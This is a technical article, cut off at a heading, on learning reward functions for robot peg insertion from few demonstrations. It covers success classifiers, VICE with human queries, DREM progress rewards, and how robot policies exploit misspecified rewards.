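# Learning reward functions for robot manipulation from few demonstrations

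## What a reward has to tell a robot, and what a few demonstrations leave open

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called a reward that scores how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. For a robot that has to insert a plug or thread a nut, somebody has to write a program that turns camera images and force readings into a score. *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2020) describes this as work that takes expertise in the task and a good deal of trial and error, especially when objects touch. The alternative is to record a few successful attempts at the task, called demonstrations, and fit the reward to them.

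### A peg, a hole and five recordings

As an example, a robot arm holds a 10 cm peg over a block with a matching hole. Its tip starts 10 cm above the block's top face, and the task is complete when at least 5 cm of the peg is in the hole. These proportions are close to those of a simulated task in *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning* (2026), which has a 10.5 cm peg and a required depth of 5.25 cm. The arm has a fixed camera, a wrist camera and a force and torque sensor. A person has guided it through five ten-second demonstrations, all successful.

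The state is the situation at one moment: where the arm and the peg are, how they are moving, what presses on what. The robot has only its sensor readings to go by, and Wu and colleagues simply treat those readings as the state. An action is one command to the arm, such as a velocity for the gripper. Their simulated arm receives five commands a second, so ten seconds make fifty actions. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action from what the robot senses, and a rollout is one attempt at the task by the policy in training. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, the return of a rollout is

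*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 for seating the peg adds about 0.61 to the return if it comes at step 50 and about 0.37 at step 100, so a quick insertion is worth more than a slow one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Whatever the designer wants and the reward leaves out has no influence on that search.

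### What changes at the moment of touch

In contact-rich manipulation, the outcome depends on touch and force between objects. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) limits the category to tasks that cannot succeed without sustained physical contact. This includes peg insertion but excludes obstacle avoidance, which a robot can do without touching anything.

While the peg moves through the air, a one-millimetre error in the command produces roughly a one-millimetre error in position. At the face of the block, the same error can determine whether the peg slides in, comes to rest on the rim, or tilts and wedges. Tsuji, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics*, name this sensitivity to slight deviations as a reason classical models of the physics struggle.

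The robot also has trouble seeing whether a peg has entered the hole. A peg on the rim and a peg that has just entered differ in height by a few millimetres, and the gripper and peg often block the view. Images also give no direct measurement of force, as Tsuji and colleagues point out. *TacGooseBumps (TacGB)* (2026) describes the same problem in USB insertion, where the camera view changes little between the connector touching the faceplate and entering the socket, but the robot should switch from searching sideways to pushing forward.

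A reward computed from images has this weakness too. Wu and colleagues tested VICE-RAQ, an earlier method that learns a reward from camera images, on two simulated insertion tasks, and its success rate was still zero after 150,000 training steps. They suspect that similar images got similar rewards even when the contact was different. This has some support, since the method reached 10% success when the peg started exactly above the hole but never succeeded when it started close by and misaligned.

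### Copying the motion or inferring the aim

The first of two ways to use the five recordings is behaviour cloning. It treats each recording as a list of sensor readings paired with actions, and trains the policy to produce the recorded action for each reading. It needs no reward and no trial and error, but according to Li and Brock (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, methods that map observations directly to actions usually need hundreds or thousands of demonstrations per task. A policy that learns mainly from successes also gets little supervision on how to notice a coming failure or recover from one, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026). For example, if the cloned policy drifts 3 mm and the peg lands on the rim, none of the five recordings shows how to recover, because all of them are clean insertions.

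Reward learning tries instead to infer what the person was trying to achieve, and leaves the robot to find the actions by practice. The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from behaviour and looking for the reward that would explain it. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then used the inferred reward to train a policy. Their example was driving, a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. A reward is attractive because it describes the task compactly, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that it remains a useful basis when the learner's situation differs mildly from the expert's. The recordings need not contain actions; Wu and colleagues used a demonstration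 without them.

Practicing with a reward wears out hardware and can take a real arm past its safety limits. Li and Brock show that a robot can also learn from little data without a reward. Their robot breaks one demonstration into contacts with surfaces and joints, explores around the recorded path, and takes a few human corrections. They report over 90% success on seven real tasks. The method makes up for the lack of data with prior knowledge, in the form of a fixed set of four constraint types (translation, rotation, plane and free space) that its designers chose by hand.

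### Three rewards for the same five successes

Suppose somebody does want a reward for the peg. Here are three candidates, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Height:** (10 − *h*)/15, where *h* is the height of the tip in centimetres above the block's top face, negative below it.
- **Time:** the seconds since the start, divided by ten, with a ceiling of 1.
- **Seated:** 1 if at least 5 cm of the peg is in the hole, otherwise 0.

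All three are 0 at the start of every recording and 1 at the end. They come apart in situations that no recording contains.

| Situation | Height | Time | Seated |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of any of the five recordings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Peg on the rim, 2 mm off centre, after 10 s | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Peg lowered beside the block, tip 5 cm below the top face, after 4 s | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

A person picks "seated" without thinking because they know what pegs are for, but the recordings don't contain that knowledge. Progress estimates, which score a moment by how much of the task is done, often start from a label like "time", even though it looks like a silly candidate.

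Inverse reinforcement learning uses a stricter definition of fit, under which a reward fits if the demonstrated behaviour is the best possible behaviour under it. "Time" fits trivially, because no action changes the clock and every policy is therefore equally good over attempts of a fixed length. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions the constant reward as a trivial case, and adds that rescaling a reward does not change the behaviour. A more serious problem arises when the same behaviour is optimal under two rewards with different aims. This happens with "height" and "seated" if the hole was directly below the starting point and the person took the quickest way down.

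Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed breaking the tie by picking the reward that most separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This heuristic is still needed with more recordings of the same kind. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data, and found that demonstrations always leave some. They also point out that this ambiguity is often harmless. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same best policy, the algorithm can pick any of them.

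### Why successes say little about failures

One of their theorems applies to the peg. Demonstrations by an optimal expert constrain the reward in the states the expert visits, but the reward elsewhere can take any value as long as the steps leading out of the visited region are penalized enough to keep leaving unattractive. A reward of 5 for every step spent on the rim is compatible with perfect insertions if the penalty for stepping onto the rim exceeds the total reward for staying there. From the usual starting point, the best policy is still to insert the peg. But a policy in training will land on the rim by accident, and staying there may then earn it the most reward.

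The theorem assumes endless data from an optimal expert in a world with finitely many states. Five recordings by a person fall short of all three assumptions. If training only fits scores to recorded frames, nothing enforces even the proviso. The value of the rim then depends on how the model happens to extrapolate to an out-of-distribution state, meaning one unlike those in its training data. *Robometer* (2026) notes that reward models frequently have to score such states, because a robot that explores fails in ways that its training data do not cover.

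A skilled demonstrator makes this worse. Li and Brock observe that people who know a task well use as little contact as they can, so the recording holds too little force data to show which surfaces guided the motion. If the five insertions are clean, they therefore contain less information about the rim. Even a complete record of the peg's path would not identify the contacts, since physically different contacts can produce the same motion. *ConCent* (2026) makes this objection to rewards that track an object's position, because they depend on where the object ends up and not on how contact was made or broken.

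Borrowing other people's data is of limited help. *Position* (2026), which argues for collecting bad robot behaviour on purpose, finds that most public robot datasets contain almost exclusively successes. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) similarly finds that three large and widely used collections (Open X-Embodiment, DROID and BridgeData) have few examples near the boundary between acceptable and failed behaviour. The peg's reward still needs negative examples, which are states or rollouts labelled "not successful", preferably ones that look a lot like success.

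### Sparse and dense rewards

"Seated" is a sparse reward, which the robot receives only when the task is complete. The learned version is a success classifier, a model that predicts from sensor data whether the task is complete. "Height" is a dense reward, which the robot receives at many steps for partial success.

The argument for dense rewards is that sparse ones give a policy little to learn from early in training. A policy that moves more or less at random rarely seats a peg, so nearly every rollout returns zero, and a near miss scores the same as a wild swing. In the simulations of Wu and colleagues, policies trained with a sparse reward never succeeded within the training budget. But a dense reward was not enough by itself. A handwritten one based on the gripper's distance from its target worked satisfactorily on a round peg with 2.4 mm of clearance, but much worse on a USB plug with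 1.0 mm, which also has to be turned the right way. These results cover only two tasks with three random seeds each, so they illustrate the argument but don't settle it. A dense reward also assigns values to many more states, which leaves more values that can be wrong.

### Inaccurate rewards and exploited ones

A wrong reward value does not always matter. Reward misspecification is a difference between the behavior a reward encourages and the behavior the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to rank outcomes as the true objective would. A model that scores every seated peg 0.8 instead of 1, and everything else 0, is inaccurate but harmless, because it ranks outcomes correctly.

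Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward by exploiting the difference between a misspecified reward and the task, instead of doing the task. Suppose "height" gives a reward at each of fifty steps, and two policies both reach the rim at step 10. The first leaves the peg there and receives 0.67 for each of the remaining forty steps, a total of about 26.7. The second lifts the peg 2 cm, searches for thirty-five steps at 0.53 each, and seats it for the last five at 1 each, a total of about 23.7. The first policy gets more reward, with or without discounting at γ = 0.99, although it never inserts the peg and the second always does.

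Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if the rewards rank some two policies in opposite order, as "height" and "seated" do here. They show that if every policy that acts partly at random is allowed, every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Practically any learned reward fails by this standard, and they concede that the definition is conservative.

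Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the earlier definition too strict to be useful. They start from a base policy, which is some existing behaviour that the designer had in mind, and count a reward as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the states that policy visits. Hacking occurs when training on the reward breaks this correlation and the robot ends up with less true reward than the base policy earned. If a cloned policy seats the peg in six attempts out of ten, for example, and training lowers that to two while the learned reward climbs, the robot is hacking the reward. A learned reward that only raises successes to seven is mediocre, but it hasn't been hacked. This definition is more practical for robots because it includes a measurable baseline.

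A good correlation between a proxy reward and the true reward guarantees little. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking even where the two had a significant positive correlation, and only one of the four environments tested had a negative one. "Height" rises along with true progress in all five peg recordings. A sixth successful recording, held back as a test, would confirm that correlation but would provide no information about the rim.

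### How few is few

"Few demonstrations" can mean one recording or a few dozen, and that count often excludes most of the data used. Wu and colleagues used a single demonstration, but their simulated robot also worked backwards from the seated peg, trying 500 random actions at every step. Li and Brock supplemented a single demonstration with the robot's exploration and human corrections.

Pre-training can use orders of magnitude more data. *DenseReward* (2026) trains its reward model on 26,579 episodes, about 7.6 million frames, including collisions, misses and falls. *Robometer* uses RBM-1M, a collection of more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms that includes failed attempts, and compares its model with others trained on 100,000 and 300,000 trajectories. If a model pre-trained on this much data then needs five recordings of a new peg, those five are the data needed to add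 the task. A comparison with a reward fitted only to five recordings must also count the model's pre-training data, labelled failures, and any practice or corrections used to learn the reward.

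## Success classifiers as sparse rewards

Using "seated" as a reward requires judging whether the peg is in the hole, which a person can usually do at once from the camera image. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, point out that reinforcement learning needs too many attempts for a person to judge each one. Instead, the person labels a small set of frames, and a success classifier trained on those labels scores the rest.

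### Building the classifier

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give a recipe that later work has reused. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains a real robot arm by reinforcement learning while a person watches and sometimes takes over. The recipe for each new task goes roughly like this:

1. Choose cameras that show whether the task is complete, crop the images to the relevant area and shrink them to 128 × 128 pixels. For inserting a memory module into a motherboard, the classifier used two wrist cameras.
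2. Steer the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse (a 3D mouse) and click its button when the task is complete. Those frames get the label 1 and all others the label 0. About 200 positive and 1,000 negative frames are typical, which corresponds to some ten attempts of ten seconds and takes around five minutes.
3. Feed each image to ResNet-10, a small network that has already learned general visual features from the ImageNet photo collection. A two-layer network on top turns those features into a score *f*, and the sigmoid function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), turns the score into a probability of success.
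4. Adjust the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log *p* for a frame with label 1 and −log(1 − *p*) for a frame with label 0. A confident mistake is expensive: a score of *p* = 0.99 for a peg on the rim costs 4.6, and a score of 0.1 costs only 0.1. One hundred training iterations are enough.
5. Look for frames that the classifier gets wrong, in either direction, record more like them and train again. Luo and colleagues did this for some of their tasks.

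The resulting classifiers scored between 95% and 99% accuracy, depending on the task.

The five peg demonstrations alone would provide little data for training a classifier this way. At ten frames a second they contain 500 frames, and if the peg is seated for only the last half second of each demonstration, only 25 frames are positive. The person would have to hold the seated peg in view for longer and also record failures on purpose. HIL-SERL also collects the classifier's data separately, and gathers another 20 to 30 demonstrations to train the policy.

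### From a probability to a reward

One option is to give a reward of log *p* at every step, where *p* is the classifier's estimated probability of success. This reward comes from *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which treats control as making an event, such as "the peg is seated", likely to happen at some point. The reward is 0 when the classifier is certain of success, −0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and −4.6 at *p* = 0.01.

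This reward is not strictly sparse. Singh and colleagues note that log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which gives the policy some guidance. But neural networks can also switch from "failure" to "success" over a tiny change in the image, which removes that guidance. To smooth the transition, they used mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Mixup helped a lot on two of their three simulated tasks and hurt slightly on the third.

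If the reward is never positive, a policy can score higher by crashing early, unless the designer adds a penalty for safety stops. An attempt that spends 100 steps at *p* = 0.01 totals about −460, while one that triggers a safety stop after ten such steps totals about −46.

The other option is to apply a threshold to the classifier's success probability *p* and give a reward of 1 or 0. HIL-SERL gives a reward only when the task is completed. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) gives 1 when *p* exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore gets no more reward for a failure with *p* = 0.2 than for one with *p* = 0.01. Raising the threshold removes some false positives (failures that receive the reward) but adds false negatives (successes that receive nothing).

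### Why a policy finds the classifier's mistakes

A classifier trained only on frames from the five demonstrations could fail in the same way as the "height" reward. It could classify all of those frames correctly using the gripper's height and still give a high score to a peg beside the block.

A classifier with this flaw can cause problems as a reward, even if it could sort somebody else's videos well, because training a policy is a search for high scores. The robot's early attempts vary, and a few end in unusual states. If the classifier mistakenly gives one of those states a high score, training makes the actions that led there more likely, so the robot returns and collects the reward again. The classifier is then wrong on a growing share of frames, even though it has not changed. A frozen classifier, which gets no new labels after its initial training, keeps rewarding the same mistake.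 Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) call such states "adversarial" in *SERL*, the software package on which HIL-SERL builds.

Singh and colleagues argue that a frozen classifier avoids this only if its negative examples cover the entire state space, and nobody can collect such a set for a real arm. On their three real-robot tasks, a policy trained on a frozen classifier succeeded in none of its ten test trials.

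That result is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. In simulation, the same researchers also trained policies on the true sparse reward, which a policy cannot exploit, and most of those runs also failed on the two harder tasks. Some of the frozen classifier's failures may therefore come from the difficulty of ever reaching the goal by chance. Comparing the classifier's score with the true outcome during training would separate the two causes. If the score rises while the outcome stays at zero, the policy is exploiting the classifier.

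### False positives do more harm than false negatives

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested false-positive and false-negative rewards separately. Their simple task was to move a robot arm's gripper to a target position, with a positive reward within a small distance of the target and a negative one elsewhere. Using the same learning algorithm throughout, they flipped negative rewards to positive with a fixed probability in one set of runs and flipped positive rewards to negative in another. The arm still learned the task at a very large false-negative rate, but performance fell sharply as the false-positive rate rose.

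They explain the difference by noting that a false positive encourages the policy to return to a state that does not complete the task. A false negative slows learning and perhaps leads to a worse solution, but the policy can still earn rewards in other successful states, and these steer it toward completing the task.

This explanation fits a trained classifier better than it fits their experiment, because random flips don't repeatedly reward any particular failure. On average, flipping a given fraction of either kind of reward narrows the gap between the rewards for success and failure by the same amount. The asymmetry under random flips probably arises because a policy in training fails much more often than it succeeds, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false rewards than true ones. A trained classifier can have this problem too, as well as the one Lin and colleagues describe,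 since it rewards the same wrong state every time.

When successes are rare, even an accurate classifier can reward far more failures than successes. Suppose that the peg's classifier scores one failure frame in a thousand as a success, that an attempt lasts 100 frames, and that errors on different frames are independent. The probability that a failed attempt receives no false reward is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so about 9.5% of failed attempts receive at least one. If one attempt in 1,000 truly succeeds, then 1,000 attempts contain about 95 rewarded failures and one rewarded success, so about 99% of the rewarded attempts are failures.

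Now suppose the classifier has no false positives but misses half of the successes. The robot then needs an average of 2,000 attempts to get its first reward instead of 1,000. At ten seconds each, that takes about five and a half hours instead of just under three. The delay is significant, but the first reward is for actually seating the peg. A classifier that rejects every seated peg, however, gives the robot no reward to learn from.

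Real errors are correlated because neighbouring frames look almost the same. If errors come in runs of ten frames, the same error rate affects only about 1% of failed attempts, but about 91% of rewarded attempts are still failures. Giving the reward only after several positive frames in a row would remove nearly all independent errors, but it does not work on clustered ones, because a peg resting in a misleading position produces positive frames for as long as it stays there.

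The share of false rewards falls as the policy improves. Under the original assumptions, if the policy succeeds half the time, about 9% of rewarded attempts are actually failures. Demonstrations help the policy reach that success rate because they put true successes into the training data from the start. HIL-SERL draws half of every training batch from a store of demonstrations and human corrections.

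An accuracy figure hides most of this. In a test set with the 200-to-1,000 mix, a model that labels every frame a failure is 83% accurate. HIL-SERL's classifier for the memory module was 97% accurate. With that mix, if all its errors were false positives, it would wrongly reward 3.6% of failure frames. If the errors were also independent, nearly every failed attempt of 100 frames would earn a reward. Yet Luo and colleagues report a policy that succeeded every time on that task, so the errors can't have followed that pattern. Many may have been in frames close to the moment of the click, where the right label is debatable and a mistake does little harm.

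Measuring the false-positive rate directly takes many frames. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 1,000 independent failure frames could still have a true error rate of 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about a quarter of failed attempts would earn a false reward. Frames from a person's recordings also provide little information about the states the policy will reach.

### Using the policy's own states as negatives

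VICE, a method from Fu and colleagues, takes the missing negatives from the states the policy visits. The user supplies examples of success and no failures. As the policy practises, VICE adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's training set with the label 0 and retrains the classifier. If the policy gets a high score by leaving a peg beside the block, the training set will soon contain hundreds of such frames labelled 0. Retraining on them lowers the score, so the policy has to try something else.

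VICE's classifier has a particular form, which Singh and colleagues give as

*D*(*s*, *a*) = exp *f*(*s*, *a*) / [exp *f*(*s*, *a*) + π(*a* | *s*)]

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy picks action *a* in state *s*, and *f* is the learned reward. Training pushes *D* towards 1 on the success examples and towards 0 on the policy's own data. In theory, once training converges, *f* equals the log-probability of success, the same reward as before.

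The procedure closely resembles generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. In GAIL, a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's states and actions from the policy's, while the policy learns to make them indistinguishable. GAIL would use every step of the five peg demonstrations as positive examples and so reward the robot for moving as the person did, whereas VICE would use only images of the seated peg and let the robot seat it by any route.

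VICE labels every visited state as a negative, including real successes, which becomes a problem when the policy starts to succeed. Suppose that each training batch contains equal numbers of positives and negatives, and that a fraction *q* of the negatives are seated pegs. If those look exactly like the user's examples, the best probability an ordinary classifier can assign to a seated peg is 1/(1 + *q*). This is 1 at the beginning, 0.67 when half the negatives are successes, and 0.5 when all of them are.

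In this ideal case, the classifier's output *p* for a seated peg never falls below 0.5, and its output for states that appear only among the negatives goes towards 0, so log *p* still ranks success first. A fixed threshold, however, can remove the reward for success entirely. With PAKT's cut-off of 0.85, this would happen once more than about 18% of the negatives were successes.

The ideal case is also unlikely with few examples. If the user's images show five insertions, the network can memorize their lighting or the exact angle of the gripper and reject the robot's own successes, which differ slightly. More success images make memorizing harder. Singh and colleagues say that VICE usually needed around 50,000 of them to learn from camera input. It also needed millions of practice steps, and each example had to include an action as well as an image.

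They changed the method to make it usable on a real arm. Their version takes negatives from all past practice, which allows a more efficient learning algorithm. It fills in the missing actions by sampling them from the current policy, so photographs of the finished task are enough. On its own, this version reliably solved one of their three real tasks, with 80 success images for each. They don't report how the scores of true successes changed during training, so it is unclear whether the problem with successful policies caused the failures.

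### Asking a person about the highest scores

Singh and colleagues' other remedy was to ask for a few more labels while the robot practises. At fixed intervals, the system picks the frame with the highest success probability since the last question and asks a person whether it shows success. It then adds the labelled frame to the training set and retrains the classifier. If the policy began to exploit frames with the peg beside the block, the system would soon show one to the person, whose "no" would supply the missing negative example.

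Asking for a label on the highest-scoring frame is unusual. Active learning systems often ask about the cases where the model is least certain, but the researchers found that this worked poorly here. Uncertain frames are plentiful and mostly failures, and labeling them more accurately does little to improve the policy. Only high-scoring frames can be false positives, so labeling them targets the most harmful mistakes.

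They tested the idea on a real arm whose only input was 84 × 84 pixel colour images. The tasks were to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and slide a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The person answered 25, 50 and 75 questions respectively, which covered 0.2% to 0.4% of the practice steps. Training took 1.5 to 4 hours. The table gives the success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Frozen classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
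|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Only the combination solved all three tasks, and simulations with five runs per method support the same conclusion. Ten trials are few, but luck in the trials is unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 100%. A different training run might still have produced a different result.

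The combined method uses the answers differently from how they are used alone, keeping only the frames that get a "yes". A "no" adds nothing because VICE already labels everything the policy visits as a negative. The frames it keeps show the robot's own successes, which VICE would otherwise count only as negatives. On the mug task, 25 questions raised VICE's success rate from 0% to 100%, which suggests that a lack of varied positives caused much of its difficulty.

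The book task also shows an advantage of a classifier over a single goal image. The shelf had several free slots, and the example images showed the book in more than one of them. The trained policy usually put the book in the nearest slot. With a reward based on similarity to one goal image, it would have put the book in the same slot from every starting position.

None of these tasks depends on a contact hidden from the camera. Wu and colleagues' simulated insertions did, and the combined method almost always failed on them. A person's answers help only if the classifier's input contains the information needed to reproduce them.

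### Choosing hard negatives in advance

More recent systems have mostly gone back to frozen classifiers and focused on the data. SERL includes VICE as an option, but Luo and colleagues used ordinary binary classifiers for the two tasks with learned rewards, cable routing and moving an object between bins. They used no learned reward for their most precise task, inserting a component into a circuit board, because the arm held the part rigidly and the gripper's position was enough to check success. HIL-SERL used classifiers for every task except whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, where a person judged the result at the end of each attempt.

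PAKT (2026) is mainly a method for guiding the arm by hand during training, but Johannsmeier and Narang also describe their classifier data in detail. They follow HIL-SERL's network and training settings but collect more frames, about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives for each task. The operator holds a button while the task is in a successful state, and every frame recorded in that time becomes a positive.

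They include hard negatives, which are failures that look much like success. Their examples are partly inserted parts, parts that sit unevenly, and a memory module touching the wrong slot. For the peg, similar examples might be a tip resting on the rim, a peg wedged at an angle, a peg inserted 4 cm when the task requires 5 cm, and a peg beside the block. Recording 3,000 negatives at ten frames a second takes only five minutes, so most of the work is thinking of the right failures.

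After 20 demonstrations and training with human corrections, PAKT's policies succeeded in 100% of trials on a peg with about 2 mm of clearance, 98% on a memory module, and 99% on each of two parts for a data-centre computer tray. Each policy had 100 trials, and only the memory module figure averages several training runs (five). The results show that a frozen classifier can support near-perfect insertion, but not how much the hard negatives contributed, because Johannsmeier and Narang never trained a policy without them. Their comparison with HIL-SERL changed the arm's controller and how the operator guides it, but kept the same kind of reward.

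The operator is another reason for caution. In both HIL-SERL and PAKT, a person watches the practice and takes over when the policy gets stuck or goes astray. If the robot lingered in a position that the classifier wrongly rewarded, the operator would probably soon step in. The operator may therefore be correcting for the classifier's mistakes as well as the policy's, and neither paper separates the two. A robot that practised overnight with the same frozen classifier and no operator would not have this protection.

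The basic method is now a standard part of robot-learning software. *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, in the documentation of the open-source package RLinf, explains how to train an image classifier with success and failure labels. Its example uses three failures for every success, while HIL-SERL used five and PAKT used two. Some general-purpose reward models, such as Robometer, now include a success detector trained on many tasks, so users might not have to train a new one for each task.

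Hard negatives also make the reward sparser. A classifier that has seen only pegs in the air and pegs in the hole may give a half-inserted peg an intermediate score, and with log *p* as the reward, that score would encourage the policy to insert the peg further. Once the designer labels half-inserted pegs as failures, the classifier learns to score them close to zero, like pegs in the air. This prevents the robot from stopping halfway, but the robot must then learn from the demonstrations and the operator that partial insertion is progress.

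## Progress estimated from the order of events in a demonstration

Demonstrations contain information that could distinguish a half-inserted peg from a peg in the air. In a successful recording, later frames usually show more of the task finished than earlier ones, so the order of the frames can serve as the label, without anyone marking them by hand. Progress is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the task the robot has done, and using it as the reward function rewards the policy for partly completing the task.

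### When the peg has to come out again

Suppose all five demonstrations lower the peg at a steady 1.5 cm per second, which covers the 15 cm in ten seconds. A rollout follows the same path, but the peg enters at a slight tilt and wedges 2 cm down. The robot pulls it out until the tip is 1 cm above the block, straightens it and then seats it.

| Moment in the rollout | Elapsed time (ceiling of 1) | Distance from seated position | Expected future reward | Progress along a demonstration |
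|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s: wedged, 2 cm deep | 0.8 | 3 cm | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 10 s: withdrawn, 1 cm above the block | 1 | 6 cm | 0.74 | 0.6 |
| 16 s: seated | 1 | 0 cm | 1 | 1 |

Elapsed time rises whatever the robot does. The distance column is a proxy for the distance to a goal image, which is how much the current camera picture differs from a picture of the finished task. By that measure, pulling the peg out counts as lost progress because it moves the peg away from where it should end up.

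Expected future reward, or value in reinforcement learning, is the return that a given policy is expected to collect from the current state onwards. The table assumes a single reward of 1 for seating the peg, five steps a second and γ = 0.99, so the wedged peg has a value of 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67. The value rises during the withdrawal, as it should, but it depends on the policy. The wedged peg has a value of zero under a policy that only pushes down. Progress is supposed to describe the task, and so to be the same for any policy in the same situation.

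The last column gives the point in a clean demonstration at which the peg was at the same height. This value falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as the robot withdraws the wedged peg, even though withdrawing it is correct. The wedged peg should arguably have scored below 0.8, since the robot still had to withdraw it, but five clean insertions contain no evidence that a wedged peg needs to be withdrawn.

### DREM: order in a learned space

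Wu and colleagues, whose insertion experiments came up earlier, call their method DREM. It uses progress directly as the reward and starts from one demonstration. A few dozen frames are too little data to train a network on camera images, so the method generates more in a simulator by working backwards:

1. Start from the seated peg, and give this state depth 0.
2. Try 500 random actions from there and record the sensor readings after each. These states get depth 1.
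3. Keep the state whose gripper pose is closest to the second-to-last frame of the demonstration. Try 500 random actions from it to get the states of depth 2.
4. Continue back through the demonstration until the gripper is above a set height, which counts as the start region.

The direction makes sense because a seated peg can be in only one place, while a peg in the air can be almost anywhere. A fifty-step demonstration would yield about 25,000 states, each labeled with its number of steps before the end. The labels are rough. If a random action pushes down on a seated peg, the peg stays seated, but the resulting state is still labeled as one step before the end.

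A network then learns to turn each state into a vector of 128 numbers. Its inputs are images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera and the last eight readings of the force and torque sensor. Let θ be the angle between the vector for a state *s* and the vector for the goal, and let *d*(*s*) = 1 − cos θ be the distance between them. The reward is

*R*(*s*) = 1 − *d*(*s*) / *d*(*s*₀)

where *s*₀ is the starting state. This gives 0 at the start and 1 at the goal. If the start is at distance 1.5 and a peg on the rim is at distance 0.6, the peg on the rim gets a reward of 0.6. A state farther from the goal than the start gets a negative reward.

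A triplet loss incorporates the order of events using three states: an earlier one, a later one and the goal. For two states *n* steps apart, the gap is the earlier state's distance to the goal minus the later state's distance.

- If *n* is more than 4, the loss is max(0, 0.04*n* − gap). Two states ten steps apart incur no loss once the later one is at least 0.4 closer to the goal.
- If *n* is 4 or less, the loss penalizes a gap below 0 or above 0.04, so that neighbouring states get similar rewards.

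These conditions can't all hold at once, so training produces a compromise. A five-step gap should be at least 0.2, but it is the sum of a four-step gap and a one-step gap, neither of which should exceed 0.04. The network also learns to reconstruct its inputs from the 128 numbers, which discourages it from discarding information about images and forces.

Wu and colleagues tested the reward by running four scripted policies on the simulated peg. In a direct insertion, the reward rose roughly linearly from 0 to 1. When the peg first touched down off-centre, the reward stayed level while the arm searched for the hole, then rose again once the peg went in. In a failed search, where the peg slid away from the hole until it lost contact with the surface, the reward dropped abruptly below 0.1 when the vertical force vanished. Random movement produced a reward close to 0.

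The drop in the failed search shows that the reward distinguishes contact from no contact, which cameras struggle to do. But a peg that has just left the surface isn't back at the start, and a reward of this kind would discourage a robot from lifting the peg when it needs to try again.

On both simulated insertion tasks from the first section, the round peg and the USB plug, DREM's reward led to a higher success rate than the sparse reward, the handwritten distance reward and the image classifier. A version of DREM that learned the reward from images alone also beat those three, but it learned more slowly than the full version and reached a lower success rate. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to the force signals. However, the policy trained with the full reward also received force readings as input, while the other policy received only images, so the comparison doesn't show how much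 of the gap came from the reward and how much from the policy's input.

DREM assumes that the best policy for a task never revisits a state. A clean insertion satisfies this assumption. The reward can still fall during a clumsy rollout, as it did in the failed search. But the method cannot count a step back as progress even when the task requires one, such as withdrawing a wedged peg or turning the hand back to grip a light bulb again.

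Working backwards is also poorly suited to force readings. In *Learning Dense Reward with Temporal Variant Self-Supervision*, Wu, Luo and Li (2022) found that replaying backward-sampled actions forwards did not necessarily reproduce the recorded forces. Restoring a simulated state with the right force reading also took a lot of computation. One likely reason for the mismatch is that friction opposes the peg's motion in either direction, so pulling it out produces different forces from pushing it in.

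Their alternative samples forwards. The simulated robot starts from points along one or two demonstrations and takes branches of ten steps, with each action differing from the demonstrated one by an angle of 15 to 45 degrees. The branches spread most in the middle of the task, where the robot has the most freedom. The method uses DREM's reward formula but trains differently. Images determine where a state lies in the learned space, forces and velocities determine the step to the next state, and the loss penalizes disagreement between the two. The loss doesn't explicitly place later states nearer the goal, so that ordering has to emerge indirectly. In a simulated joint-assembly task, the reward rose from 0 to 1 in a successful attempt and fell below 0 in a failed one. In the only policy comparison, on door opening with three runs per reward, training converged faster with this reward than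 with a distance reward or a sparse one.

### Predicting the fraction of the recording

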